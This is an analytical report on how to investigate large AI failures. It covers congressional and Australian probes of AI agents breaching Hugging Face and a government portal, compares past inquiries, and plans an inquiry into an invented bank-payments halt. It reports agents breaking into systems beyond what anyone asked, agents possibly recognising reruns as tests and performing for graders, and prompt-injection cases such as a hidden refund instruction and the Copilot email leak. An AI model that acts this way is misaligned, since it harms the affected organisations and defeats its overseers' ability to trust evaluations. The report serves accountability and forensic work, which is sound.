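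Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry in September through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026), he gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent his own letter with a deadline of 24 September. He asked about earlier containment failures, the limits OpenAI had put on its outside reviewers, and whether changes to its newest model, Astra, made it harder to monitor. These are close to the questions the reviewers had agreed not to examine.

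Nobody has to answer a senator's letter, but a Senate committee can follow it with a subpoena. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when the Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Blumenthal may be able to take over the questions with a stronger panel, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, where he has been the senior Democrat. That panel would suit the kind of inquiry that worked after the financial crisis. For its 2011 joint report by Levin and Coburn, staff from both parties spent two years reading the same internal records from a few banks, rating agencies and a regulator.

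Australia's parliament opened an inquiry after OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal in June. The portal was used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. According to the prime minister's account, reported by Johnson, OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general email inbox. Parliamentary committees can summon people and documents within Australia, but they have no practical way to make engineers in San Francisco testify. OpenAI has customers in Australia, which may give the committees more leverage than their legal powers do.

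Criminal investigators would have a different problem, because American hacking law requires that someone intended to get into a computer without permission. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, notes that in many of the known cases no person had asked the agent to break into anything. Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. Such a law would give prosecutors a reason to investigate, but it would also discourage any employee who knew about the warnings from speaking. The two proposed boards are designed to avoid this by not assigning blame.

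### What the parties want

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On election night Markey wrote, in reply to someone who hoped for televised trials of technology executives, that Democrats would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Democrats have since promised to investigate AI companies, data centres, chip exports and the White House's ties to the industry.

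Members of Congress have not agreed on who should investigate a large AI failure. Chris Van Hollen, who ran for Senate leader, wanted a joint committee on AI, but the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea. Some House Democrats who are about to lead committees have lobbied against a special panel because it would take work from theirs. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised a similar objection, saying that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. If nothing changes, five or six committees may each investigate part of the same failure.

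The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The argument for this approach is that companies can start at once and change the arrangements as the technology changes. Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman, argued along these lines at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, asking how useful a rule could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then.

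A voluntary accord is weak because it depends on the company's goodwill just when the company has the most to lose. OpenAI cooperated with its reviewers in August, but the review still could not examine OpenAI's decisions. A company facing lawsuits over a payment system failure would have much stronger reasons to keep investigators out.

Not all Republicans in Congress agree with the president. Mike Lawler, a Republican, has joined the Democrat Josh Gottheimer on a bill that would require the NSA to review powerful models before release. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, signed a letter with Cantwell in October that called for stricter federal testing and standards (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Cruz hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Moran co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety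 with two Democrats. Its members plan to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond, but a caucus has no power to demand evidence.

The biggest dispute between Congress and the industry may be over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced together, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting. Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not yet agreed. The outcome could decide whether New York keeps its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

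Any law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the Democrats are far short of two-thirds. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Congressional investigations don't have to meet these requirements, so the new majority will probably hold a lot of hearings and issue a lot of subpoenas before it passes a law or creates a board.

### Would an AI failure divide the parties as 2008 did?

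Voters care about AI but have not clearly divided over it. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two issues, and people can oppose data centres over electricity bills without fearing rogue agents, so it shows little about voters' views on AI safety. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey is more useful. It found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the government to regulate it, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. That gap in trust may reflect views of Trump, who was president by then, more than views of AI.

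At the December hearing, the two sides gave almost the same explanation for the attacks. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said that companies could not claim their models were "simply too strong or unpredictable to control" if they left gaps in their own systems. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank wary of new regulation, said that the Hugging Face attack and others like it "trace back to human decisions". They disagreed only about whether to write new rules for developers, as Frost and his colleagues want, or to have agencies such as the FTC enforce existing laws, as Chilson wants.

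In 2008 people who wanted different remedies usually blamed different causes. If that link stays weaker for AI, an inquiry would have a better chance of agreeing on the facts. But an inquiry in which both parties agreed might still miss an important cause, because both sides had reasons to prefer the human explanation. It supports Frost's case for making companies responsible and Chilson's for ordinary liability law. The evidence that training had rewarded agents for this sort of conduct is harder to turn into either remedy.

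A string of failures in November showed how hard it is to settle quickly what caused a large failure. A Microsoft service went down, JPMorgan Chase had a software problem, and every flight in the United States stopped for hours. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026), Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI had caused the disruption. Citing someone in the industry whom he would not name, he told Fox News that the theory "kind of makes sense to me". A day earlier Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, had said there was "no possible way" that the aviation agency's AI planning system had helped ground the flights. The agency had traced the problem to a router upgrade at a radio site in Arkansas. Microsoft blamed its outage on work to expand its network, and JPMorgan said it had no evidence of a cyberattack.

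Duffy's explanation is specific and would be easy to check, but Mullin's is neither. They belong to the same cabinet, so their disagreement was not partisan. Microsoft and JPMorgan were also describing their own failures, and no independent body was responsible for checking their accounts.

A failure that cost people their savings or wages would be more partisan than these outages, because the government's choices would be among the possible causes. Democrats could point to the voluntary accord, the smaller CISA and the dismissed board. Republicans could reply that agencies had neglected their existing powers, or that the Democrats' proposals would not have covered the incident, which might be true of Lieu's bill. After an AI failure in 2027 or 2028, the parties would be arguing over who had blocked a law, with a presidential election approaching, whereas in 2010 they were arguing over whether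 to repeal one that Congress had just passed.

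## What the inquiries show when compared, and a plan for an inquiry into an AI failure

Seven of the investigations left enough of a public record to compare.

| Investigation | Who appointed it | Who set its scope | What it could compel | Time taken | Did it split? | Records opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCIC | Party leaders in Congress, six members to four | Congress, with 22 topics | Testimony and documents in the US, if some of each side agreed | 20 months | Yes, into three accounts | Nearly 2,000 documents, over 300 interviews |
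| Senate subcommittee | A standing panel, with staff from both parties | The two senators | Testimony and documents | 29 months | No | Over 700 documents |
| Iceland's commission | Parliament, mostly by office | Parliament | Almost everything, including bank secrets | 16 months | No | Loans by named group, letters to accused officials |
| FSA on RBS | The FSA, with two reviewers chosen by MPs | The FSA, under pressure from MPs | It already held the files | About a year | No | The report only |
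| SEC and CFTC on the Flash Crash | The two agencies | The two agencies | Records of the markets they regulate | 5 months | No | The report, but not the trading accounts |
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack | The company | The company | Its own files | 5 weeks | No | The report only |
| METR and Redwood researchers | Agreement with OpenAI | The same agreement, with dates set by OpenAI | Nothing | 4 weeks, with six days on site | No | Up to 30 verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning |

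### Which differences mattered

Access to the underlying records is the factor most closely associated with whether people accepted an inquiry's facts. When investigators could read WaMu's pay plans, Iceland's individual loans or the futures exchange's log of trades, people who disliked their conclusions still mostly accepted their account of events. Even the FCIC's members disputed only one important number.

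How members are appointed and how votes are divided among them also seems to matter. The FCIC was the only inquiry that split, and the only one in which rival party leaders picked the members and one side could publish without the other. Levin and Coburn were party politicians too, but neither could outvote the other. The rival reviews of SVB's failure suggest that it matters who chooses the investigators.

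Narrow questions helped the Senate staff agree, but Iceland's commission also agreed when answering a broad one. Time doesn't seem to explain much about which inquiries agreed, since the Senate inquiry took longest and agreed, while the FCIC took longer than Iceland's commission and split. Publishing records didn't make people accept the conclusions either. The FCIC published more than any other inquiry, and its report was the most disputed. Publication is still justified because it let outsiders check the work afterwards.

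These patterns are weak evidence. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six differences, especially when some differences occur together, as in Iceland, where the inquiry had both unusual powers and no party seats. Four of the cases concern the same crisis and two the same attack. A single institution writing about itself can't split, so the "No" beside OpenAI's inquiry means very little. None of the seven settled how much each cause had contributed. A plan for an AI inquiry should therefore aim to establish facts that most people accept, and promise less about how to divide the blame.

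### The accident-board model

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) avoids several of these problems because it is already in place when an accident happens. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then moved it out in 1974 because the department regulated the system whose failures the board had to explain. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the president nominates its five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them.

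The NTSB's reports name a probable cause and contributing factors, without assigning percentages to them. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The board found that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. It gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for the workers who removed and refitted parts. It listed ineffective oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, as a contributing factor. That finding would have been harder to make if the NTSB were part of the Department of Transportation, as the regulator is.

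The board cannot order changes, but by its own count, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

Critics of the OpenAI review have this model in mind. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". But the NTSB is good at its job because of its experience as well as its access. It has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. An AI board would spend its first years learning what an ordinary failure looks like, and it would probably have to investigate a very unusual one during that time.

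### An invented failure

Suppose six banks let AI agents manage their outgoing payments. Four use a model from one developer, Alder, and two use one from another, Birch. At 9:10 one morning, a data supplier mistakenly reports that a seventh bank, Castle, has missed a large payment. Alder's agents hold back their banks' payments to Castle. Castle, now short of incoming money, starts paying other banks late, and Birch's agents treat the late payments as confirmation of the report. By 10 o'clock, the agents at all six banks are holding back payments to one another's banks. Staff don't get the payments moving again until the following evening. Wages arrive late, some small companies fail, and the losses come to 100 units.

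Two causes stand out. Both models overreacted to a report that nobody had confirmed, and the banks had let agents hold payments without staff approval. The developers would emphasise the missing approval, and the banks the overreaction.

### Preserving evidence in the first hours

Restarting payments has to come first, but the engineers who do it may accidentally destroy evidence. Wijk and colleagues report that this happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when the company replaced its package store on 6 July to shut out the agents and also erased every message they had left there. OpenAI told the reviewers that nothing critical to the attack was missing from that period, but nobody can check this now.

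Computer investigators collect first whatever disappears first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems. The contents of the chips' memory disappear almost at once and are probably lost. Next comes the context, the full text the model was processing when it made its decision, including its instructions and any documents it had looked up. If nobody logs the context, it usually disappears with the request. Network traffic and the memory of the machines running the agents follow. Logs, document stores and the agents' saved notes last longer but keep changing. The model and its training data last longest.

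Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the developer holds the evidence that lasts longest and often explains the most, while the organisation that suffers the harm may have only the evidence that vanishes quickly. In the payments case, the banks would have to save the context within hours, but the inquiry could ask Alder and Birch for the models a week later, provided they had agreed not to change them.

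A bank regulator should therefore be able to send a preservation order on the first morning to the six banks, Castle, the data supplier, the payment network and both developers. The order would require them to stop all automatic deletion, copy each agent's state before restarting it, and keep the exact version of each model. If copying an agent's state would delay wages, they should restart the agent without a copy and record what they lost.

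An order can't recover transcripts that nobody stored. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. Banks have good privacy reasons to want such an agreement. The only transcripts would then be the banks' own, so regulators would need to require banks to keep them before anything goes wrong. Evidence is lost even in aviation, despite its long experience. The NTSB listed the loss of the cockpit voice recording among the safety issues in the Alaska Airlines case.

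Each organisation should also compute a digital fingerprint of every file it saves, which changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprints would reveal later tampering, but they can't show that the evidence was complete to begin with. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what AI agents do, makes the same point about tamper-evident logs. To check for gaps, investigators need a second record to compare with the first. Here the payment network's own log would list every payment that arrived, so they could pick 100 missing payments at random and look for the agent that had held each one. OpenAI's reviewers used the same method to find out how many transcripts they lacked.

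Companies can miss incidents even when they search for them. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that its models had broken into three companies' systems. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic later found a fourth break-in among sessions it had overlooked.

### The evidence an inquiry needs

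Ezell and colleagues group the evidence into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. An inquiry into the payments failure would also need the staff's messages, because people made some of the important decisions.

| Evidence | Who probably holds it | What it could establish | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The banks, perhaps the developers | What each agent received, wrote and did | Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the decision |
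| Model versions and change logs | Alder and Birch | Which model acted, and whether an update had changed its behaviour | Outsiders can't easily verify the version |
| Tool records | The banks, the data supplier, the payment network | What the false report contained, and which payments stopped when | The organisations' clocks may disagree |
| Safeguard settings | The banks and the developers | Which limits and approval steps were on that morning | Someone may have changed them during the repair |
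| Staff messages | Every organisation | Who knew about earlier false alarms, and who removed the approval step | People say the most sensitive things by phone |

Investigators could use the transcripts to trace each held payment back to its origin. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), based on a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, describes how to work backwards from an action to find whether it came from a user's message, the agent's stored memory, a scheduled trigger or the agent's own earlier reasoning. The remedy would differ depending on whether an agent at one of the Alder banks held its first payment because of the false report or because of a note it had saved after a real default months earlier.

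The exact time of each action matters in an inquiry. OpenAI's transcripts recorded when each run began and ended but not when the agent took each action, so the outside reviewers had to reconstruct approximate times. In the payments case, a difference of two minutes could show whether Birch's agents followed Alder's or reacted to the false report themselves.

Staff messages are the evidence companies will least want to give up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission about early signals. Staff may not have understood those signals, or they may have understood them and carried on. An outsider would need the messages from those weeks to tell which.

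### Appointing the members

Ideally, a permanent board like the NTSB would conduct the inquiry. The United States has no such board for AI, so the first large failure will probably need an improvised one. Congress could still prepare by agreeing on a list of candidate members before anyone knows which companies or administration the inquiry will embarrass.

Five members would be enough. Party leaders should not appoint any of them, but both parties' leaders should have to accept all five as a group. Two should be a retired judge and someone who has run accident investigations, because they would know how to handle evidence. The other three should understand AI systems, bank payments and the economics of financial panics. The chair should hire the staff jointly with a member whom the other party's leaders nominate, since joint hiring worked at the FCIC. A fixed term, with dismissal only for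 misconduct, would protect the members from being dismissed as the Cyber Safety Review Board's members were.

The AI expert will be the hardest member to find, because most people who know the leading models well have ties to a developer. If the inquiry excluded all of them, it would depend on the companies' engineers to explain the evidence. It is better to publish every member's ties and keep anyone with a tie to Alder out of decisions about Alder. If someone challenges a member's impartiality, an outside judge should rule on the challenge instead of the other members, who did so in Iceland.

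Requiring both parties' consent could prevent an inquiry from starting. To reduce that risk, a court could draw the members from the list by lot if the leaders haven't agreed after two weeks.

### Fixing the questions before seeing the evidence

The members should publish their questions before they open the files. Once the evidence is in, everyone can see which questions will hurt whom. For the payments failure, these would cover most of the ground:

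1. Which payments stopped, when, and in what order?
2. What information did each agent have when it held its first payment?
3. Would the agents have held payments if the report had carried the label "unconfirmed", or if staff had had to approve each hold?
4. What did each company know about earlier false alarms, and what did it do about them?
5. What else was unusual that morning?

The last question is deliberately vague because investigators who look for something specific can miss other evidence. In 2010, investigators of the Flash Crash looked for one huge sale and found it, but missed Sarao's fake orders in the same market.

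At the same time, the members should decide what counts as a held payment, how to measure the losses, and whether an agent that followed badly written instructions counts as having misbehaved. The dispute over subprime loans shows how much can depend on such choices.

Investigators learn things they did not expect, so the members should be able to add to the fixed questions at any time if they publish the reason and the date, but they should never be able to drop one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) worked this way in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They fixed the plan for one of their experiments in advance, added two tests after seeing some results, and disclosed the additions.

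### Separating facts from blame

The inquiry should decide what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and leave punishment to courts and regulators. In Iceland, prosecutors could not use what people told the commission as evidence against them. An AI inquiry should copy this rule for interviews, so that employees who ignored a warning would have less reason to keep quiet. The rule should not cover documents, because companies would then hand over their most damaging emails to make them useless in court. People who lost money could still sue.

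An inquiry can only partly separate cause from blame. The NTSB doesn't punish Boeing, but readers who learn that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to train its workers will blame Boeing. At most, an inquiry can make each finding a claim that someone could test. "If staff had had to approve each hold, most payments would have continued" may be hard to prove, but unlike "The banks were reckless", it doesn't depend on a standard of conduct.

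Remedies belong in a separate document too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains the attack and then sets out the company's plan for preventing another. This is useful to customers, but an author who already has a plan has a reason to find the causes that the plan would fix.

### Reporting in stages

The public will want an explanation within days, and someone will offer one. After the outages of November 2026, one cabinet secretary suggested on television that AI was responsible while another denied it. If an inquiry says nothing for a year, the public will hear only from people like them.

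The payments inquiry could publish a timeline after 30 days, along with a list of what it doesn't yet know, but say nothing about causes. After six months it could add the evidence on each agent and any test results. Its findings on causes would follow after 12 to 18 months. The NTSB works roughly like this. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes within six weeks and finished the investigation about a year after the crash. If the payments inquiry found in its second week that other banks had the same settings, it should say so immediately.

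Early reports can do harm because people tend to keep believing the first account they hear. The false story about the SEC's 2004 rule kept circulating after several corrections. Each later report should therefore begin by listing the errors in earlier ones.

### Rules for dissent

Members should vote on each finding separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole report. All ten FCIC members agreed that lenders had lowered their standards, but people remember the 6–4 vote on the report. The payments inquiry might record 5–0 votes on the timeline and the missing approval step, and a 3–2 vote on whether Alder should have foreseen the overreaction.

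Dissenters should get the same space as the majority, in the same volume. They should also see the final draft at least a month before the vote. Thomas complained that at the FCIC they saw it four days before. In return, dissenters should name the finding they reject and the evidence that would change their minds, which would make it harder to write a dissent that doesn't address the majority's findings.

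Drafts contain mistakes, so the companies should be able to comment on them, as RBS's former chief executive did. The inquiry should then publish a log of every change it made in response, since readers of the OpenAI review did not get one.

### Releasing the data

Before it starts, the inquiry should set a date for releasing its data, so that nobody can delay the release after seeing the conclusions. It could publish the timeline, the agents' instructions and the safeguard settings. Outside researchers who agree to confidentiality rules could study the transcripts in a secure facility, with customers' names removed, and run their own tests on the models. The inquiry should not publish the models or any details that would help someone cause another halt.

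Researchers hired by Alder and researchers who want to shut Alder down should have access on the same terms. After the Flash Crash, only economists who had worked for the CFTC could see which accounts had traded, so others couldn't fully check their conclusions.

Banks would object that the transcripts reveal how to frighten their agents. This objection is serious for the first few months, until the banks have changed their systems, and weaker after that, so the transcripts should be released after the changes.

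### What investigators can conclude with different access to the models

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call full access to a model and its training records "white box", access to the records of its use "grey box", and access only to its behaviour "black box".

| Access | What investigators would have | What they could conclude about the payments failure | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original model, its training records and all logs | Whether the same model overreacts again when one condition changes, and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour | How people and other banks would have reacted |
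| Partial | The banks' logs, instructions and settings, but not the model | Which agent acted first, what it had read, and which safeguards were off | Why the model reacted as it did |
| None | The payments that stopped, and public statements | The order of events between banks, and whether banks with one developer's model stopped earlier | Whether the model, the false report or the bank's settings produced the reaction |

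Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour to corrupted training data, with high confidence. The firm can rule out some other explanations from its logs and has medium confidence in the remaining ones. The regulator sees only the outputs, and the developer updates the model before the regulator tests it, so the regulator's confidence is low. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their framework as a first attempt that nobody has yet tested on a range of real investigations.

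In their example, the most confident conclusion comes from the developer, which also has the most to lose. This would be a problem in the payments inquiry, because the public would have no reason to believe Alder if it reported with high confidence that its model was fine. The inquiry's own staff would need full access to the model and a way to confirm that the one Alder hands over is the one that ran that morning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable record linking each action to a model version, but no standard method of producing one exists yet.

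In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain this case using only public information. They could list plausible causes, including weak filters and a model that failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's. They couldn't determine why the assistant had complied, because they had neither its logs nor its reasoning.

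If Alder gave the inquiry full access and Birch refused, the report would contain embarrassing findings about Alder and none about Birch, and the next developer would learn to refuse. The best solution is legal powers that apply to both companies. Without them, the inquiry should state on the first page what each company withheld and avoid comparing the two.

The terms that AI companies voluntarily accept for outside investigations are improving a little. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged METR for an eight-week investigation of break-ins by its models. The Straits Times reports that METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees could share confidential information with it. Both terms go beyond what OpenAI had accepted in July. But an extension needs Anthropic's consent, so the company can still end the work by refusing one.

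### Dividing a loss of 100

Suppose the inquiry gets good access and can estimate what would have happened without each cause.

| Overreaction by the models | Missing approval at the banks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 10 |
| No | No | 0 |

If the models had not overreacted, the loss would have been 10 instead of 100, so the banks can say that the developers caused 90 per cent of the damage. If the banks had kept the approval step, the loss would have been 20, so the developers can say that the banks caused 80 per cent. As with the invented mortgage figures, both calculations are correct but the shares add up to more than 100 per cent, in this case 170. The extra 70 per cent is the part of the loss that needed both causes, which each side has blamed on the other.

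The usual way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. It introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the loss each one adds. With no loss at the start, overreaction adds 20 if it comes first and 90 if it comes after the missing approval, for an average of 55. Missing approval adds 10 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, for an average of 45, so the two shares add up to 100.

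Splitting the 70 shared units equally is a convention, because nothing in the events requires it. The models alone did twice as much damage as the missing approval alone, so one could also divide the shared units two to one. That would make the developers responsible for about 67 units and the banks for about 33.

The result also depends on how many causes the investigators count. Suppose the banks had made two separate decisions, one to drop staff approval and one to remove a cap on how much an agent could hold, and that either safeguard alone would have worked. The losses are the same, but with three causes in the calculation, the models' share falls from 55 to about 43, and the banks' two decisions together account for about 57. Describing the same conduct as two decisions instead of one moves the larger share of the blame from the developers to the banks.

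An inquiry should publish the table of four losses, which contains everything it knows, and treat any percentage split as an illustration. The NTSB reports causes without percentages. The table is also more useful for prevention because it shows that either remedy would have avoided most of the damage, so the better remedy is the cheaper or more reliable one, regardless of who is more to blame.

Combined causes are a difficulty in practice too. In April 2025 an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes "which had looked beneficial individually" might have produced the effect together.

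### Estimating the figures by running the agents again

Investigators with the models and the logs could rebuild the payment system in a simulation, start the agents from their saved states and run the morning again under each of the four conditions. They would need to run each condition many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to do this for a single agent. The software keeps the agent's steps up to a chosen point, reruns the model from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer's hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The decision to obey caused the failure, although the next step, issuing the refund, looks like the cause. Asking another model to read the transcript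 and identify the step at fault works badly. Shah cites a standard test on which the best such methods are right about 14 per cent of the time.

Shah's software can also calculate Shapley values. He tested it on an artificial case in which two steps caused a failure only when combined and a third was harmless. The correct shares for the two steps were equal and added up to 0.91. The software gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and gave the third nearly zero. This shows the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but the cases were simple and none involved tools that change the outside world, as payments do.

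In the payments inquiry, investigators could test the models' overreaction with most of the changes to an agent's history that Pakhomov and Nijkamp classify as useful. They could correct the false report, replace it with a dull message of the same length, or keep its exact words and make it appear to come from a different source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to point out an identical false claim when it was moved between the model's own reasoning and an outside source. If Alder's agents ignored the report when it appeared to come from an unknown website but acted on it when it appeared to come from the data supplier, the problem would be misplaced trust more than a general tendency to overreact.

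Reruns can mislead, sometimes without any sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored copies of each and let them continue. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had left out the computer's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores had been the same even when the runs differed, so anyone who checked only the scores would have missed the error.

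They used a fixed program instead of an AI model and did not measure how much such errors would change a model's behaviour. Their advice still seems right. Investigators should first rerun the morning with nothing changed, compare the result with the real records, and publish how often the two agree. Exact agreement may be impossible with models that run on a developer's shared servers. Shah notes that the output of such models can vary even at their most predictable setting, while a model running alone on a local machine can reproduce its output exactly. For Alder and Birch, the inquiry may only be able to show that payments halt about as often in the reruns as one would expect.

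Counting failures without any reruns can also mislead, because a feature may be common among the failures only because it is common among all the cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a set of agent safety tests in which 84.9 per cent of successful attacks came through responses from online services, but 84.6 per cent of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. Similarly, if agents built on Alder's model held two-thirds of the stopped payments, this would prove nothing by itself, since that model runs at four of the six banks.

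The simulation would also have to include all six banks, because the recorded payments stop being valid once one agent acts differently, as the recorded prices did in the Flash Crash. The agents might recognise the rerun as a test and try to satisfy whoever they thought was grading it, as the Hugging Face attackers did.

The weakest of the four figures is the loss of 20 that would have occurred if staff had had to approve each hold, because investigators can't rerun the staff's decisions. The figure is right only if staff would have stopped most of the holds. Busy staff who saw a report that a major bank had missed a payment might well have approved them. If they had approved enough holds to bring the loss to 70, the missing approval would account for 30 of the 100 instead of 80, and the Shapley shares would change from 55 for the models and 45 for the banks to 80 and 20. Investigators could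 test real bank staff in the simulation, but by then everyone in the business would know that the report was false.
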